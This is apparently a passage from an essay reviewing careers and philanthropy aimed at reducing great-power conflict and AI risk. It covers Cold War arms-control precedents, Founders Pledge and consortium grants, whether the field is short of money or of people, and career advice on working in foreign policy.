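The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Moscow wanted help, the weapons were physical objects that both sides could count, and the senators already wanted to act but needed a plan. China isn't collapsing and hasn't asked the United States to help it dismantle anything. The closest parallel in 2026 is that two governments have again agreed to deal with a technical problem before working out how. Someone with a detailed and practical plan for reporting AI incidents might find officials ready to use it.

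Other cases suggest that outside experts sometimes influence governments. Clare credits the economist Thomas Schelling with helping to inspire the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and says unofficial talks contributed to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. But analysts can also do damage, as when American analysts early in the Cold War overestimated the Soviet nuclear arsenal and so helped drive the arms race.

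### What do funders pay for now?

According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, its fund for global catastrophic risks gave $1.67 million to ten projects in 2025. The largest grant, $400,000, paid for research on how to stop a nuclear war once it has started, which gets far less attention than preventing one. Several other grants concerned AI or relations between the great powers.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
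|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | Talks on nuclear weapons and strategy among American, Chinese and Russian experts |
| INHR | $200,000 | Unofficial US–China talks on advanced AI and on AI in biology |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Plans for US–China talks on AGI and superintelligence |
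| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Lessons on AI for arms control negotiators |
| Brookings and Hoover institutions | $50,000 | Briefings for American officials on the results of US–China AI talks |

The grant for talks in northeast Asia is a good example of funding for a neglected area. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make much of what advanced AI depends on, but according to Founders Pledge they had no standing forum with the United States for discussing AI's risks. Founders Pledge has also set up a place where people who run unofficial talks can compare methods, according to its *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*.

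These sums are small compared with some earlier grants. In January 2024, donors advised by Founders Pledge gave $2.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to start a project called "Averting Armageddon".

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five more recent AI grants from the fund, worth more than $1 million in total. They paid for tests of whether AI models manipulate people, a common format for test results, a campaign to protect Britain's AI safety work, and coordination among about 130 organisations. None paid for talks between the United States and China, though the post covers only the fund's work on advanced AI, so the fund may have supported such talks separately.

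Coefficient Giving has a much broader programme. Its call for AI governance proposals covers six subjects, including international governance. Coefficient Giving says a strong proposal might receive money from its main partner or from any of more than 20 other donors who want to hear about such opportunities.

MacArthur's exit from the nuclear field reduced philanthropic funding to about $30 million a year, Founders Pledge estimates. Several remaining donors, including Founders Pledge and Carnegie Corporation of New York, formed a consortium in 2025 to make larger grants together. Its first call drew nearly 500 applicants, and 12 projects shared $5.44 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) asks applicants to show a clear and plausible link between their proposed work and a lower risk, which is sensible but very hard to do.

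The field seems to lack projects that its funders trust, and people to run them, more than it lacks money, though the evidence is mixed. The consortium turned down about 97 per cent of its applicants, which suggests that more money would have paid for more work. But Founders Pledge's fund took in $8.25 million in 2025, nearly five times what it gave away, and still had about $7.5 million in early December. It planned to spend most of that in the following quarters and wanted to be able to respond quickly to a crisis. Even so, an extra dollar given to the fund in 2025 would probably not have been spent right away.

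### Where one more person might help

Clare thinks the difficulty of putting policy into practice holds this field back more than a lack of research does. That favours jobs in government, or in think tanks that work closely with it, over purely academic careers. A doctorate or policy degree can still be worth having, because so many people compete for these jobs.

Some useful jobs are obscure. When Clare wrote the profile, the US State Department's Office of Cooperative Threat Reduction was spending about $90 million a year on one programme against the spread of dangerous weapons. A manager who made that spending 2 per cent more effective would add the equivalent of $1.8 million a year, slightly more than Founders Pledge's fund gave away in 2025.

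Clare advises people to combine knowledge of foreign policy with a second subject, build a network, and be ready to take unexpected opportunities, since the most useful policy will depend on who is in power. This advice is reasonable, but following it means spending ten years or more preparing for an opportunity that may never come. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has less time to prepare, so they have more reason to use skills they already have.

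The advice is also much easier to follow in some countries than in others. The American government closes many national security jobs to non-citizens. Clare thinks people could still do a lot of good in India or a large NATO country, but is much less sure how anyone could improve policy in Russia or China, where half of the most dangerous decisions would be made.
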